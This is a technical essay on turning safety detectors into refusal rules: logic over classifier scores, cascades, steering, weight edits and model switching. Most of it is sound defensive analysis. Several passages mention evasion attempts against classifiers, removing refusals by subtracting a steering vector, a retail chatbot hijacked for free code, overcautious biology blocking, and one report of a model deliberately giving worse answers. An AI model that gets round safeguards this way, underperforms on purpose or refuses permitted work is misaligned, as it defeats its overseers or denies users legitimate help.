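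Without the exponential factor, each world's value is the product of the detectors' probabilities, as if the categories were independent given the prompt. Only the rules add dependence, and each rule has the same weight for every prompt. The rules can express that self-harm instructions are a kind of self-harm, but not that one slang word has caused errors in several detectors. Suppose "unsafe" starts at 0.4 and a single word causes the detectors for hate, harassment and violence to score 0.6 each. With one of these categories and a rule of weight 2 linking it to "unsafe", "unsafe" rises to 0.58. With all three, it rises to 0.86, even though all the scores come from the same word.

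Fitting the weights to real labelled prompts can reduce this overcounting on average. Kang and Li also fitted weights to random simulated scores, labelling each set of scores unsafe if any category passed 0.5. These weights worked about as well as those fitted to real prompts on the two datasets where they compared the methods. Simulated scores contain no information about mistakes that real detectors share, so R²-Guard's advantage probably doesn't come from modelling those mistakes.

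Across six datasets, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 on a measure of how well scores rank unsafe prompts above safe ones, where 1 is perfect. Taking the highest score from the same category detectors averaged 0.816, and Llama Guard averaged 0.772. The comparison with the highest score is more useful because the two methods differ only in how they combine the scores. R²-Guard also flagged 98.7% of harmful prompts that had been altered to avoid detection, while taking the highest score flagged 74.7%. But that test contained no harmless prompts and used a threshold of 0.5 for every system, so some of the difference may arise because R²-Guard's rules raise scores in general.

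The number of worlds doubles with each category, so Kang and Li grouped related categories and reasoned about one group at a time. Twelve categories plus "unsafe" make 8,192 worlds, while three groups of four, each with "unsafe" added, make 96. Grouping gave similar accuracy and cut the time for this reasoning step by 94%.

A successor, *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), applied weighted rules to AI agents that act on websites. It used a language model to extract rules from policy documents and grouped them by action, such as deleting data or buying a product. Before the agent acts, the guard records each relevant fact as true or false. It then compares the probability of the situation with and without the action, and allows the action only if the difference meets a set limit. The researchers preferred this comparison because the probability itself tends to be unstable, so a fixed threshold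 on it could cause many false alarms. The guard identified 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. However, its weights account only for uncertainty about the rules. Recording a borderline fact as true or false discards the uncertainty about that fact, just as thresholding a detector does.

### The dispute over independence

Researchers in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logic, disagree about how much harm the independence assumption does. In much of their work, the training data has labels only for the whole condition, not for the individual categories. The network gives each category a probability, a formula converts these into a probability for the condition, and training adjusts the network to match the labels. An operator would do the same by labelling prompts only "refuse" or "answer" and training all the detectors through the rule.

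Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate the problem with a traffic light whose red and green lights can't both be on. If the network treats the lights as independent, the probability of obeying this constraint is

1 − P(red) × P(green)

This equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 0. Training on the constraint therefore pushes the network to give one light a probability of 0, even with no evidence about which light is off. The network then can't represent "either red or green, equally likely, but not both". The researchers proved that the same bias towards certainty applies to constraints in general. They also showed that the best solutions are usually separate from one another, which makes training harder.

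Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias came from leaving out examples that break the constraint. They represented the lights with pictures of handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and included pairs with both lights on, which break the constraint. An independent network then learned to recognise each light, although the labels indicated only whether a pair obeyed the constraint. When they removed the pairs with both lights on, the network predicted that both lights were always off. They also tested a network with one output for each combination of lights, which gave most of the probability to a single permitted combination, whichever permitted pair it was shown.

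The critics responded in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) with a task where the extra examples don't help. The labels say only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right. In 20 training runs, the independent network always learned to predict the labels, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits, with high confidence. It also couldn't represent uncertainty between the two readings while still predicting the labels, because giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1 gives each label a 50% chance too. A network with one output for each possible pair of digits could divide its probability equally between the two readings, but it needed a different training objective to do so.

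Operators can easily avoid the training problem. Van Krieken and colleagues say the most reliable way to prevent such swaps is to label the categories directly, which operators already do when they train each detector separately. They also accept that independent probabilities can represent the right answer when the input fully determines the categories.

Ambiguous prompts remain a problem. Suppose a service answers only questions about law and finance, and a user asks, "How do I get my bond back?" The user could mean bail or a savings bond, so the detectors give law and finance 0.5 each. Multiplying gives "not law and not finance" a probability of 0.25, even though the question must be about one or the other. The operator could correct this by adding a variable for the intended meaning and averaging over its two values. Law has probability 1 and finance 0 if the user means bail, and these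 are swapped if the user means a savings bond. The refusal condition is false in both cases, so its probability is 0. Both sides of the dispute accept that adding such variables can restore the missing dependence, though critics point out that systems tested on standard benchmarks usually lack them.

### Learning the combination from examples

An operator can avoid assuming independence by fitting a small model that combines the detectors' scores. This requires prompts labelled by whether they meet the condition, especially prompts that fall into several categories. A common choice is logistic regression, which converts each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), takes a weighted sum and converts the result back to a probability.

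The fitted weights can correct for shared evidence. Suppose two detectors for the same category each score 0.8, and half of all prompts belong to the category. If the detectors' errors are independent, adding their log-odds gives the correct probability, 0.94. If one detector is a copy of the other, the correct probability is still 0.8, which the sum gives when each detector has a weight of 0.5.

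A weighted sum also lets a high score make up for a low one. This suits two detectors for the same category, but not an "and" between different categories. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.68, which is even more lenient than the geometric mean. A combiner for "and" should therefore also take the product or the minimum as an input.

The operator could instead train one classifier on the whole condition, for example by training it on tax scams without labelling threats or taxation. Such a classifier can use clues that none of the separate categories captures. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared their rules with a classifier that recognised the nine kinds of misuse directly from the same model's activity. Averaged over the nine, the rules had a 0.99 chance of ranking a harmful conversation above a harmless one, compared with 0.97 for the classifier.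 The rules also caused fewer false alarms. But the classifier was trained on 9,000 harmful conversations and no harmless ones, so it had little opportunity to learn how a tax scam differs from ordinary tax advice. GAVEL doesn't need harmless examples either, which is an advantage when they are scarce. An operator with plenty of harmless examples could probably train a better classifier than the one in this comparison.

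The combiner and the single classifier for the whole condition can both account for correlated errors, but they make the rule harder to edit than a written formula, where adding an exception takes one line. With the combiner, the operator has to label examples for the new condition and refit the weights, though the detectors can stay as they are. The single classifier needs new labels and a new training run.

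A combiner that estimates the probability of every truth cell would keep more of the flexibility. For a question about law and crime, it might give these results:

| Truth cell | Probability |
|---|---|
| legal and about crime | 0.30 |
| legal, not about crime | 0.45 |
| about crime, not legal | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.20 |

The probability of any condition is the sum of the probabilities of its cells. "Not legal" has probability 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and "legal and not about crime" has 0.45. The operator can rewrite the rule without refitting anything, provided the new rule uses the same two categories. This resembles the network with one output per combination, but here each training example is labelled with its exact cell, so only one answer is correct. Ten categories would need labelled examples for 1,024 cells, so this approach is practical only for small groups of categories.

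### Two-stage cascades

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every prompt, and a second detector that needs more compute only on the prompts the first one flags. If the system refuses only when both detectors flag a prompt, the cascade acts as a logical "and". The first detector can have a low threshold, since its false alarms lead only to another check. But the second detector can't correct the first one's misses, because it never runs on those prompts.

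Suppose the low-compute detector flags 99% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and the high-compute detector would flag 95% and 0.1% if run on every prompt. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 94.1% of harmful prompts and wrongly refuses 0.01% of harmless ones. If the low-compute detector flags everything the high-compute one would, the cascade catches 95% and wrongly refuses 0.1%. Correlation therefore slightly reduces misses but removes the tenfold reduction in false alarms relative to the high-compute detector alone.

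Figures from Anthropic suggest that real cascades can be close to the correlated case. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, while a cascade that passed about 10% of traffic to a more compute-intensive second classifier refused 0.036%. If the two stages had flagged traffic independently, the cascade would have refused about a tenth as much as its second classifier alone. The comparison is rough, because the cascade used newer classifiers and some of the refusals may have been correct.

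The clearer benefit was that the cascade needed less computing power. The lighter classifier used about a third as much as the heavier one, so the cascade used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the heavier classifier on everything. The lighter classifier accounted for about 77% of that. For the production version, the team replaced it with a linear probe that reads hidden states the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has already computed. During a month in which this version ran alongside live traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier.

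The production version isn't strictly an "and". Once the probe has passed something on, the final score is

0.55 × (probe's log-odds) + 0.45 × (classifier's log-odds)

If the probe's log-odds are 4 and the classifier's are −2, the combined score is 1.3. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse, although the classifier on its own would not. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on stored conversations, a probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers did, and their scores were less correlated, as one would expect if they make different mistakes. The researchers measured the correlation between scores across a set of attempted misuse, not between errors within one truth cell, so this correlation can't be used in the error formula. They also chose the weights for each pair on the test data, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

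People who tried to defeat the production version found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. There were too few failures to tell which version is more robust.

Google DeepMind lets a confident probe decide in either direction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a probe for hacking requests with two thresholds. Below the lower one, the system treats the prompt as harmless, and above the upper one, it flags it. A language model judges only the prompts in between. As a formula, the system flags a prompt if

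(score ≥ upper threshold) ∨ (score > lower threshold ∧ language model says yes)

The "or" means the language model can't overturn a confident false alarm, but it also saves money on obvious attacks. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. The team also reports beating the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the errors, which suggests that the probe was more accurate on the cases where it was confident. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

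The two stages can also detect different categories, as in OpenAI's checks for dangerous biology. *ChatGPT Agent*, a safety report from July 2025, gives results for each stage. The fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. Multiplying 96.0% by 83.8% doesn't give the cascade's true positive rate, because the figures come from different test sets and the 96.0% covers all biology, not just dangerous biology. To measure that rate directly, OpenAI would have to run both stages on the same dangerous prompts.

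An operator who adds a cascade also has to calibrate the second, more compute-intensive detector on the prompts that reach it. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the first detector passes on 10% of prompts, including nearly all the harmful ones, about one in 100 of the prompts the second detector receives will be harmful.

For the legal assistant, the operator should use the cascade to confirm refusals. If the first detector gives a prompt a low score, the prompt can go to a reasoning model, and the assistant refuses only if that model also finds no legal question. The reasoning model would then check the question about oak roots, which scored 0.31. If both detectors had to classify a prompt as legal before the assistant answered, the assistant would refuse a legitimate question whenever either detector missed it.

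## Carrying out the action when the condition holds

The action can fail even if every detector was right. For example, a detector may correctly flag a request for hate speech, but the model may write it anyway. The risk depends on the action. Code that replaces the answer with a fixed message always blocks the original answer, but steering only makes a refusal more likely.

### Steering a model into a refusal

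In conditional activation steering (CAST), the action is to add a refusal vector to the model's hidden states. To make this vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 random instructions from Alpaca and followed each with 100 openings that refuse and 100 that comply. "Explain dark matter", for example, might continue with "Sorry I can't" or with "Sure! Let me". This gives 10,000 pairs, each containing the same instruction once with a refusing opening and once with a complying one.

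The software averages the hidden states over the opening, excluding the instruction. Each instruction appears equally often with both kinds of opening, so its subject can't explain the difference between the two groups. Principal component analysis then finds one vector for each layer, as it does for condition vectors.

On Hermes 2 Pro, the software checks for harmful prompts at layer 7. If the condition holds, it adds the refusal vector at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7.

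Because the check comes at an earlier layer, steering can start during the same pass through the model. Lee and colleagues chose the steering layers and strengths by hand. They used a strength of 26 on Danube 3 Chat, a smaller model, so an operator has to choose them again for each model.

If the condition holds, the software adds the vector for every token of the answer. But CAST checks the condition only once, on the prompt, so it can't respond to anything the model writes later. If a user asks for a dialogue between two football fans and the model's version turns into racist abuse, the steering stays off because the prompt was harmless. To catch this, the operator would need a detector that also runs on the answer, as GAVEL's does.

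### Telling detector failures from steering failures

Lee and colleagues measured how often each model refused in three situations: without steering, with steering on every prompt, and with steering only when the condition held. These are their 2024 results for two models, both now old:

| Model and prompts | No steering | Steering on every prompt | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
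| Hermes 2 Pro, harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Danube 3 Chat, harmful | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Danube 3 Chat, harmless | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |

The middle column shows how well steering works without a detector. We can use it to estimate why some harmful prompts still got an answer. Let g be the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. If the flagged prompts are otherwise like the missed ones, then

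refusal rate with conditional steering = g × (rate with steering) + (1 − g) × (rate without)

For Hermes, 83.3% = g × 98.0% + (1 − g) × 19.3%, so g is about 81%. For Danube, it is about 76%. The harmful prompts that each model answered then divide as follows:

| Model | Detector missed the prompt | Detector fired but steering failed | Total answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 15% | 2% | 17% |
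| Danube 3 Chat | 13% | 17% | 30% |

A better detector would fix most of Hermes's failures, but more than half of Danube's come from the steering. This estimate is rough, and it fails for a third model, Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused 84.4% of harmful prompts with steering on every prompt and 86.7% with conditional steering. No value of g can produce that combination. Steering may have caused the model to answer some prompts it would otherwise have refused, though the difference is only ten prompts out of 450.

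All these refusal rates for harmful prompts may also be too high. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal", "harm" and "consequences". An answer that explained how to rob a museum and added that robbery is illegal would count as a refusal.

### Replacing the answer with a fixed message

If the detector has already flagged a prompt, ordinary code can return "I can't help with that" without running the model any further, so the action can't fail. By the same estimates, a fixed message would have raised Danube's refusals of harmful prompts from 69.8% to about 87%. It would also have raised wrongful refusals from 1.8% to about 3.2%, because Danube's weak steering let it answer some harmless prompts that the detector had flagged by mistake. For Hermes, where steering nearly always worked,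 refusals of harmful prompts would have risen only from 83.3% to about 85%.

A fixed message can also include the real reason for the refusal, whereas a steered model generates its own, which may be nonsense. When Lee and colleagues steered a small Qwen model on every prompt and asked it to name two countries that use the euro, it refused on the grounds that the request was "related to my capabilities".

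A fixed message is usually better than steering for an operator who only wants refusals. Steering makes more sense when the model should still answer but differently, for instance more cautiously. Lee and colleagues point out that a condition can control most kinds of steering, not just refusal.

### Rules that steer in opposite directions

Lee and colleagues also tested rules for their five categories of prompt. A rule could make a model refuse one category or either of two, as in "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse". Llama 3.1 8B already refused many prompts about crime and hate speech. With two added conditions, it also refused legal and health questions but still answered ordinary prompts.

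Subtracting the refusal vector makes the model answer prompts that it would normally refuse. Lee and colleagues combined rules that add the vector with rules that subtract it to change which categories a model refused, but found that removing refusals for some categories could weaken the refusals they had added for others.

Their settings for Llama 3.1 8B suggest how this could happen. A rule that adds refusal uses a strength of 1.7 at layers 17 to 24. A rule that removes it uses a strength of −1 at layers 14 to 28. If both rules fire on the same prompt and use the same refusal vector v at each layer, the eight layers they share receive

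1.7·v − 1·v = 0.7·v

and the other seven receive −v. The model gets less than half the intended push towards refusal in some layers and a push against refusal in others. Both rules can fire because the prompt belongs to both categories, or because one of the detectors is wrong.

An operator can prevent this by resolving the conflict before steering. Code can evaluate every rule, then apply only the action that ranks highest in a fixed order of priority.

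### Why adding vectors is not logic

It may seem that the operator could skip the formula, give each category its own refusal vector and let the vectors add up. But addition doesn't behave like "and" or "or". If each detector adds the same vector v when it fires, the results are:

| Hate speech | Adult content | Push under "or" | Push under "and" | Push if each detector adds v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
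| yes | yes | v | v | 2v |
| yes | no | v | none | v |
| no | yes | v | none | v |
| no | no | none | none | none |

The last column matches "or" except when both detectors fire. The model then gets a double push, which may make its output incoherent.

Under the rule "if not legal, refuse", a legal question should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so subtracting the refusal vector is the wrong way to implement "not". Subtraction would push the model to answer, even if there was good reason to refuse the question.

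Adding vectors for different behaviours is even less predictable. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors that each worked well for its own task, but their sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. In another experiment, a single vector produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. The experiments used common language models and ordinary steering goals, such as making a response negative in tone.

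Hewitt's experiments show that testing vectors separately doesn't guarantee that they will work in combination. An operator who has tested one vector for refusing and another for writing formally can't assume that adding them will produce a formal refusal. Hewitt is arguing against the idea that each concept or behaviour has its own direction inside a model, so that adding directions always combines behaviours and lengthening a vector always produces more of the same behaviour.

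One objection is that Hewitt used an optimiser to find vectors that behave this way, while most people extract theirs by comparing examples. Hewitt replies that there is no clear reason to call the extracted vectors more natural, and that optimised vectors tend to steer better. This is a fair answer to the claim that the idea holds for all directions, but it doesn't show how often two ordinary vectors would interfere. Hewitt accepts that some directions may add up as expected. Operators who combine behaviours should test each combination at the strength they plan to use.

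*The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation* (Kalajdzievski, 2025) uses the same idea to build an "if … then" rule into the model itself. When the vector for a chosen concept is present in the model's activity, the rule induces a chosen behaviour. The rule remains readable because it links one named concept to one named behaviour. However, it depends on the model representing both as directions, so Hewitt's warning applies here too, especially if an operator adds several rules.

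### Editing the model's weights

Steering needs special software that intervenes in every answer. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead change the model's parameters once, so it can run without that software.

They first look for the parts of the model that matter most for refusal. They run it on harmful prompts followed by refusing or compliant openings and measure which outputs of its feed-forward layers contribute most to the difference. They keep the top 15% or 20% of these outputs, which involve less than 5% of the model's parameters. Next, they train two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the selected parameters. Finally, they add the difference between the copies to the original parameters θ:

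θ′ = θ + α·(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

The team tested this on six models with Lee and colleagues' five categories, and compared it with ordinary steering and CAST. These are the refusal rates for the crime category on two of the models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, crime | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, crime | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
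| Steering on every prompt | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| CAST | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
| Weight edit | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

CAST did about as well as the weight edit on Llama 3.1 8B but much worse on Gemma. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, its refusal rates for crime were identical to those of steering applied to every prompt, including 48.6% on harmless prompts, so its detector had apparently flagged everything. Llama 3.2 3B had the opposite problem and refused only 9.8% of sexual prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well and ran each experiment only once, but such large failures are unlikely to be due to chance.

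The weight edit worked less well for legal and health questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose from 4.4% to 42.6% for legal questions and from 12.2% to 51.4% for health questions. Some edited models also got worse at following instructions. The sexual content edit lowered Llama's score on one instruction-following test from 73.9% to 65.4%.

A more serious problem for rule writers is that an edit for one category affects others. The table doesn't show this because its harmless prompts are ordinary instructions. On a separate benchmark, the crime edit raised Gemma's refusals of legal and related requests from 30% to 95%, while the edit meant for legal questions raised them only to 75%. Kasliwal and colleagues treat this as useful transfer between kinds of harm, and it may be useful to an operator who wants to refuse them all. For the legal assistant, an edit meant to stop help with burglary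 could also stop much of the legal advice.

The edits probably affect each other because they change many of the same parts of the model. On average, 57% of the outputs selected for at least one category in a pair were selected for both.

The researchers also merged edits, which joins categories with "or". On Gemma, merging the edits for sexual content and health lowered refusals from 88.2% to 82.2% for sexual prompts and from 53.0% to 39.6% for health prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from about 6% to 1.6%. There is no obvious way to merge edits into an "and" or a "not", so an operator who needs those would have to keep the formula in ordinary code and switch between versions of the model.

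### Switching an adapter on and off

An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights that software can apply or leave out. *CLEAR* (2026) uses one to make a model respond safely to harmful prompts, and controls its strength with a detector:

h′ = (W + g·ΔW)·h

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, ΔW is the adapter, h is the input and h′ is the output. The detector reads hidden states from three layers and gives a score g between 0 and 1, so a borderline prompt gets the adapter at partial strength. As in CAST, the software computes the score once from the prompt and uses it for the whole answer.

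With the detector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama 3 8B fell from 32.3% to 0.5%. An ordinary adapter that was always on reduced it to zero, but also lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 75.1% to 66.7%. With the detector, the score was 73.5%. The original model wrongly refused 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use dangerous-sounding words innocently, compared with 4.8% with the detector and 6.4% with the adapter always on.

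The detector didn't always help in this way. On Gemma 2 2B, wrongful refusals rose from 4.8% to 9.6% with the detector but fell to 4.4% with the ordinary adapter. On the smallest Qwen model tested, the average scores for unsafe and safe prompts differed by only 0.09, yet successful attacks still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. If the adapter was almost equally strong for both kinds of prompt, much of the distinction between them must have come from the adapter itself.

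An operator could replace g with a formula that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The rule would then be readable and could use "and" and "not". But *CLEAR* trained the detector and adapter together to handle harmful prompts in general, so its results don't show how well an adapter would work under a rule written by an operator.

### Training a model to refuse part of a topic

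Training can also build the whole rule into the model, without a detector. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. The condition for refusing would be written as "political ∧ manipulative".

The researchers generated the training data by instructing the model to refuse harmful political prompts and keeping the refusals. The first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. Dropping these prompts might have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried them with progressively stronger instructions until only 0.2% were left.

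After training on these refusals, the model refused 84.8% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.5%. It also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Few of those safe prompts relate to political manipulation, so the model had learned a much broader rule than intended.

The best remedy was to train on pairs of prompts that the researchers wrote on the same topic but with different intentions. One prompt in a pair might ask for a leaflet to frighten pensioners out of voting, and the other might ask how pensioners can register to vote. In a separate comparison, adding the harmless halves of such pairs to the training data cut wrongful refusals of similar new prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful halves fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

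Wrongful refusals on XSTest also fell, from 15.2% to 5.2%, when the team replaced harmless answers from another model with answers from Qwen itself. Training on another model's answers may change how a model responds in general, but the team had also checked one set of data more carefully than the other.

A model trained to refuse needs no extra software when it runs, but its refusal rule is harder to read and edit than a written formula. Training suits a stable policy with a boundary that is hard to express as separate categories.

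### Sending the request to another model

Instead of refusing a request, the system can pass it to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that looked high-risk to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the system as it later applied to Fable 5 and 5.1. Classifiers check for four kinds of request: offensive hacking techniques, biology with both helpful and dangerous uses, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and some work on building advanced language models. A request in any of these categories triggers the action, so the condition is an "or". But biology requests go to Opus 5 and hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so the system must also identify which category the request matched.

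The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch even if the user's question was harmless. They can also stop an answer partway through, which CAST's single check can't do. After a switch, the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user changes it back. If they do, the original request may trigger another switch because it is still in the conversation.

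The default is different for developers who use the model through Anthropic's API. Unless they set up a fallback, the API returns only a code indicating that the model stopped, and their own software has to determine what the user sees.

Sending a request to another model makes false alarms less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, so the condition can be broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that it could release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier. Anthropic expected many false alarms, and users soon encountered them. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a news article, shows Claude switching to a weaker model when asked basic questions about cancer. Anthropic described the safeguards as "overly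 conservative".

In August, Anthropic updated the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Questions about symptoms and lab results became much less likely to trigger a switch. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up to reduce the switches.

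Some false alarms also cost users money. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those about biology, to discourage organised attempts to defeat the classifiers.

Fable 5 originally had a third action besides blocking and switching. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it deliberately gave worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Users may not notice a worse answer, and then they can't report a false alarm. Anthropic's help page now lists these prompts among those that cause a switch, with a notice and a label showing which model answered.

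Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the first model's abilities. Anthropic sends biology questions to Opus 5 because that model is less able to help someone make a weapon. Switching wouldn't stop hate speech, which a much weaker model can also write. An operator who wants to prevent it can use a fixed message or a second model that refuses such requests more reliably.

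## Refusing everything outside one permitted topic

The rule "refuse unless the question is about law" needs only one detector, and if the refusal is a fixed message, nearly all the rule's errors come from that detector. The rule refuses whenever the detector doesn't fire, so the model wrongly refuses legal questions the detector misses and answers off-topic questions it mistakes for legal ones.

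### How the mix of prompts changes the result

Suppose the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Two services each use it on 1,000 prompts. On a law firm's client site, 900 of the prompts are about law, while on a general news site only 100 are.

| | Law firm (900 legal) | News site (100 legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions answered | 855 | 95 |
| Legal questions refused | 45 | 5 |
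| Off-topic prompts refused | 95 | 855 |
| Off-topic prompts answered | 5 | 45 |
| Share of answers that are off topic | 0.6% | 32% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 32% | 0.6% |

The law firm's assistant rarely gives off-topic answers, but nearly a third of its refusals are of legal questions it should have answered. The news site's assistant has the opposite problem, with nearly a third of its answers off topic.

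The best threshold depends on how harmful each mistake is, as well as on the mix of prompts. If p is the calibrated probability that a prompt is about law, refusing it has an expected harm of p times the harm of a wrongful refusal. Answering it has an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of an off-topic answer. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as harmful as an off-topic answer, the assistant should refuse only when 10p < 1 − p, or when p is below about 9%.

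An off-topic answer usually costs the operator little, but the share of off-topic prompts can rise quickly if people start visiting a service for its off-topic answers. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how developers discovered in March 2026 that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot would write Python code. One of them found a way to send it requests from other software, another connected it to a coding tool, and Chipotle soon changed the product to stop this. If 8,000 coding requests reached the law firm's assistant on top of its usual 1,000 prompts, it would answer 405 off-topic prompts instead of 5, and 32% of its answers would be off topic. The real figure would probably be higher, since people who want free code will keep rewording a request until it gets through.

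### Adding a harm detector

A legal assistant may also need to refuse some legal questions, such as "How do I hide my savings from my wife before the divorce?" The operator can add a harm detector, making the rule "refuse if not legal or if harmful", ¬L ∨ H. If this detector has the same error rates and the errors are independent, the assistant answers a harmless legal question only when both detectors classify it correctly, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time.

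| Prompt | Answered with the legal detector alone | Answered with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| legal, harmless | 95% | 90.25% |
| legal, harmful | 95% | 4.75% |
| off topic, harmless | 5% | 4.75% |
| off topic, harmful | 5% | 0.25% |

Adding the harm detector almost doubles wrongful refusals of harmless legal questions, from 5% to 9.75%, but the assistant stops answering most harmful ones. The detector makes little difference to off-topic prompts, because the topic rule already refuses most of them. If fewer than one legal question in 20 is harmful, the harm detector adds more wrongful refusals than correct ones. It may still be worthwhile if the harm is serious, but the operator should give it a high threshold.

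Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, saw a similar increase when they tested a system Uber uses to keep its customer-facing assistants within their purpose. A language model checks each message against a written list of permitted requests. When the team added a list of prohibited requests, the model blocked 8.2% of legitimate messages, up from 3.6%. It also caught slightly more of the messages it was meant to block, but overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. This isn't a direct test of the arithmetic, because a single model judged both lists together.

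A topic detector can block many harmful prompts without being trained on any. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained two small off-topic classifiers for Singapore's government technology agency and paired harmful prompts from the public benchmark HarmBench with randomly chosen assistants. The classifiers flagged 83% and 99% of the prompts as off topic. Random pairing makes this easy, since few of the prompts would have matched the assistant's subject. But a topic detector would probably let through the question about hiding savings, because it is about divorce law.

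### Turning the detector around

Lee and colleagues tested this kind of rule with CAST, their conditional steering method. They changed "refuse legal questions" into "refuse everything except legal questions" just by reversing the comparison between score and threshold, without new training data or a list of forbidden topics.

The new rule refuses exactly the prompts that the detector does not accept, so both rules make mistakes on the same prompts, such as the question about oak roots. An operator who has measured the detector's errors for one rule can use the same figures for the other.

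The restriction also worked on four categories that were not used to train the detectors: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. This makes sense because the detector only has to find that a prompt doesn't resemble the permitted topic, so it doesn't need to recognise malware. But all four came from a list of harmful uses, so they provide less evidence about how well the restriction works on harmless topics such as homework or recipes.

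To explain why the method worked better for hate speech than for legal opinion, Lee and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between the permitted category's training prompts and the test prompts of all the other categories. They used vectors from a sentence transformer, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The restriction increased refusals of the other categories more when this distance was greater. Hate speech is unlike most other requests, while legal questions can overlap with many topics, such as crime, health, gardening and money.

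This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to five condition vectors, and the measure may exaggerate the difference. It averages refusals over every category except the permitted one. Many models already refuse hate speech, so refusals have less room to rise there than in other categories. The average can therefore rise more when hate speech is the permitted category than when legal opinion is. In practice, operators want assistants for law, health or banking rather than hate speech, and those subjects overlap with many others.

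For most categories, CAST also did better than a prompt telling the model to answer the permitted category and refuse the rest. That comparison is now out of date. Lee and colleagues published per-category settings for three small models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B. In Lei and colleagues' OffTopicEval, which used system prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 25% of plainly off-topic questions, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%.

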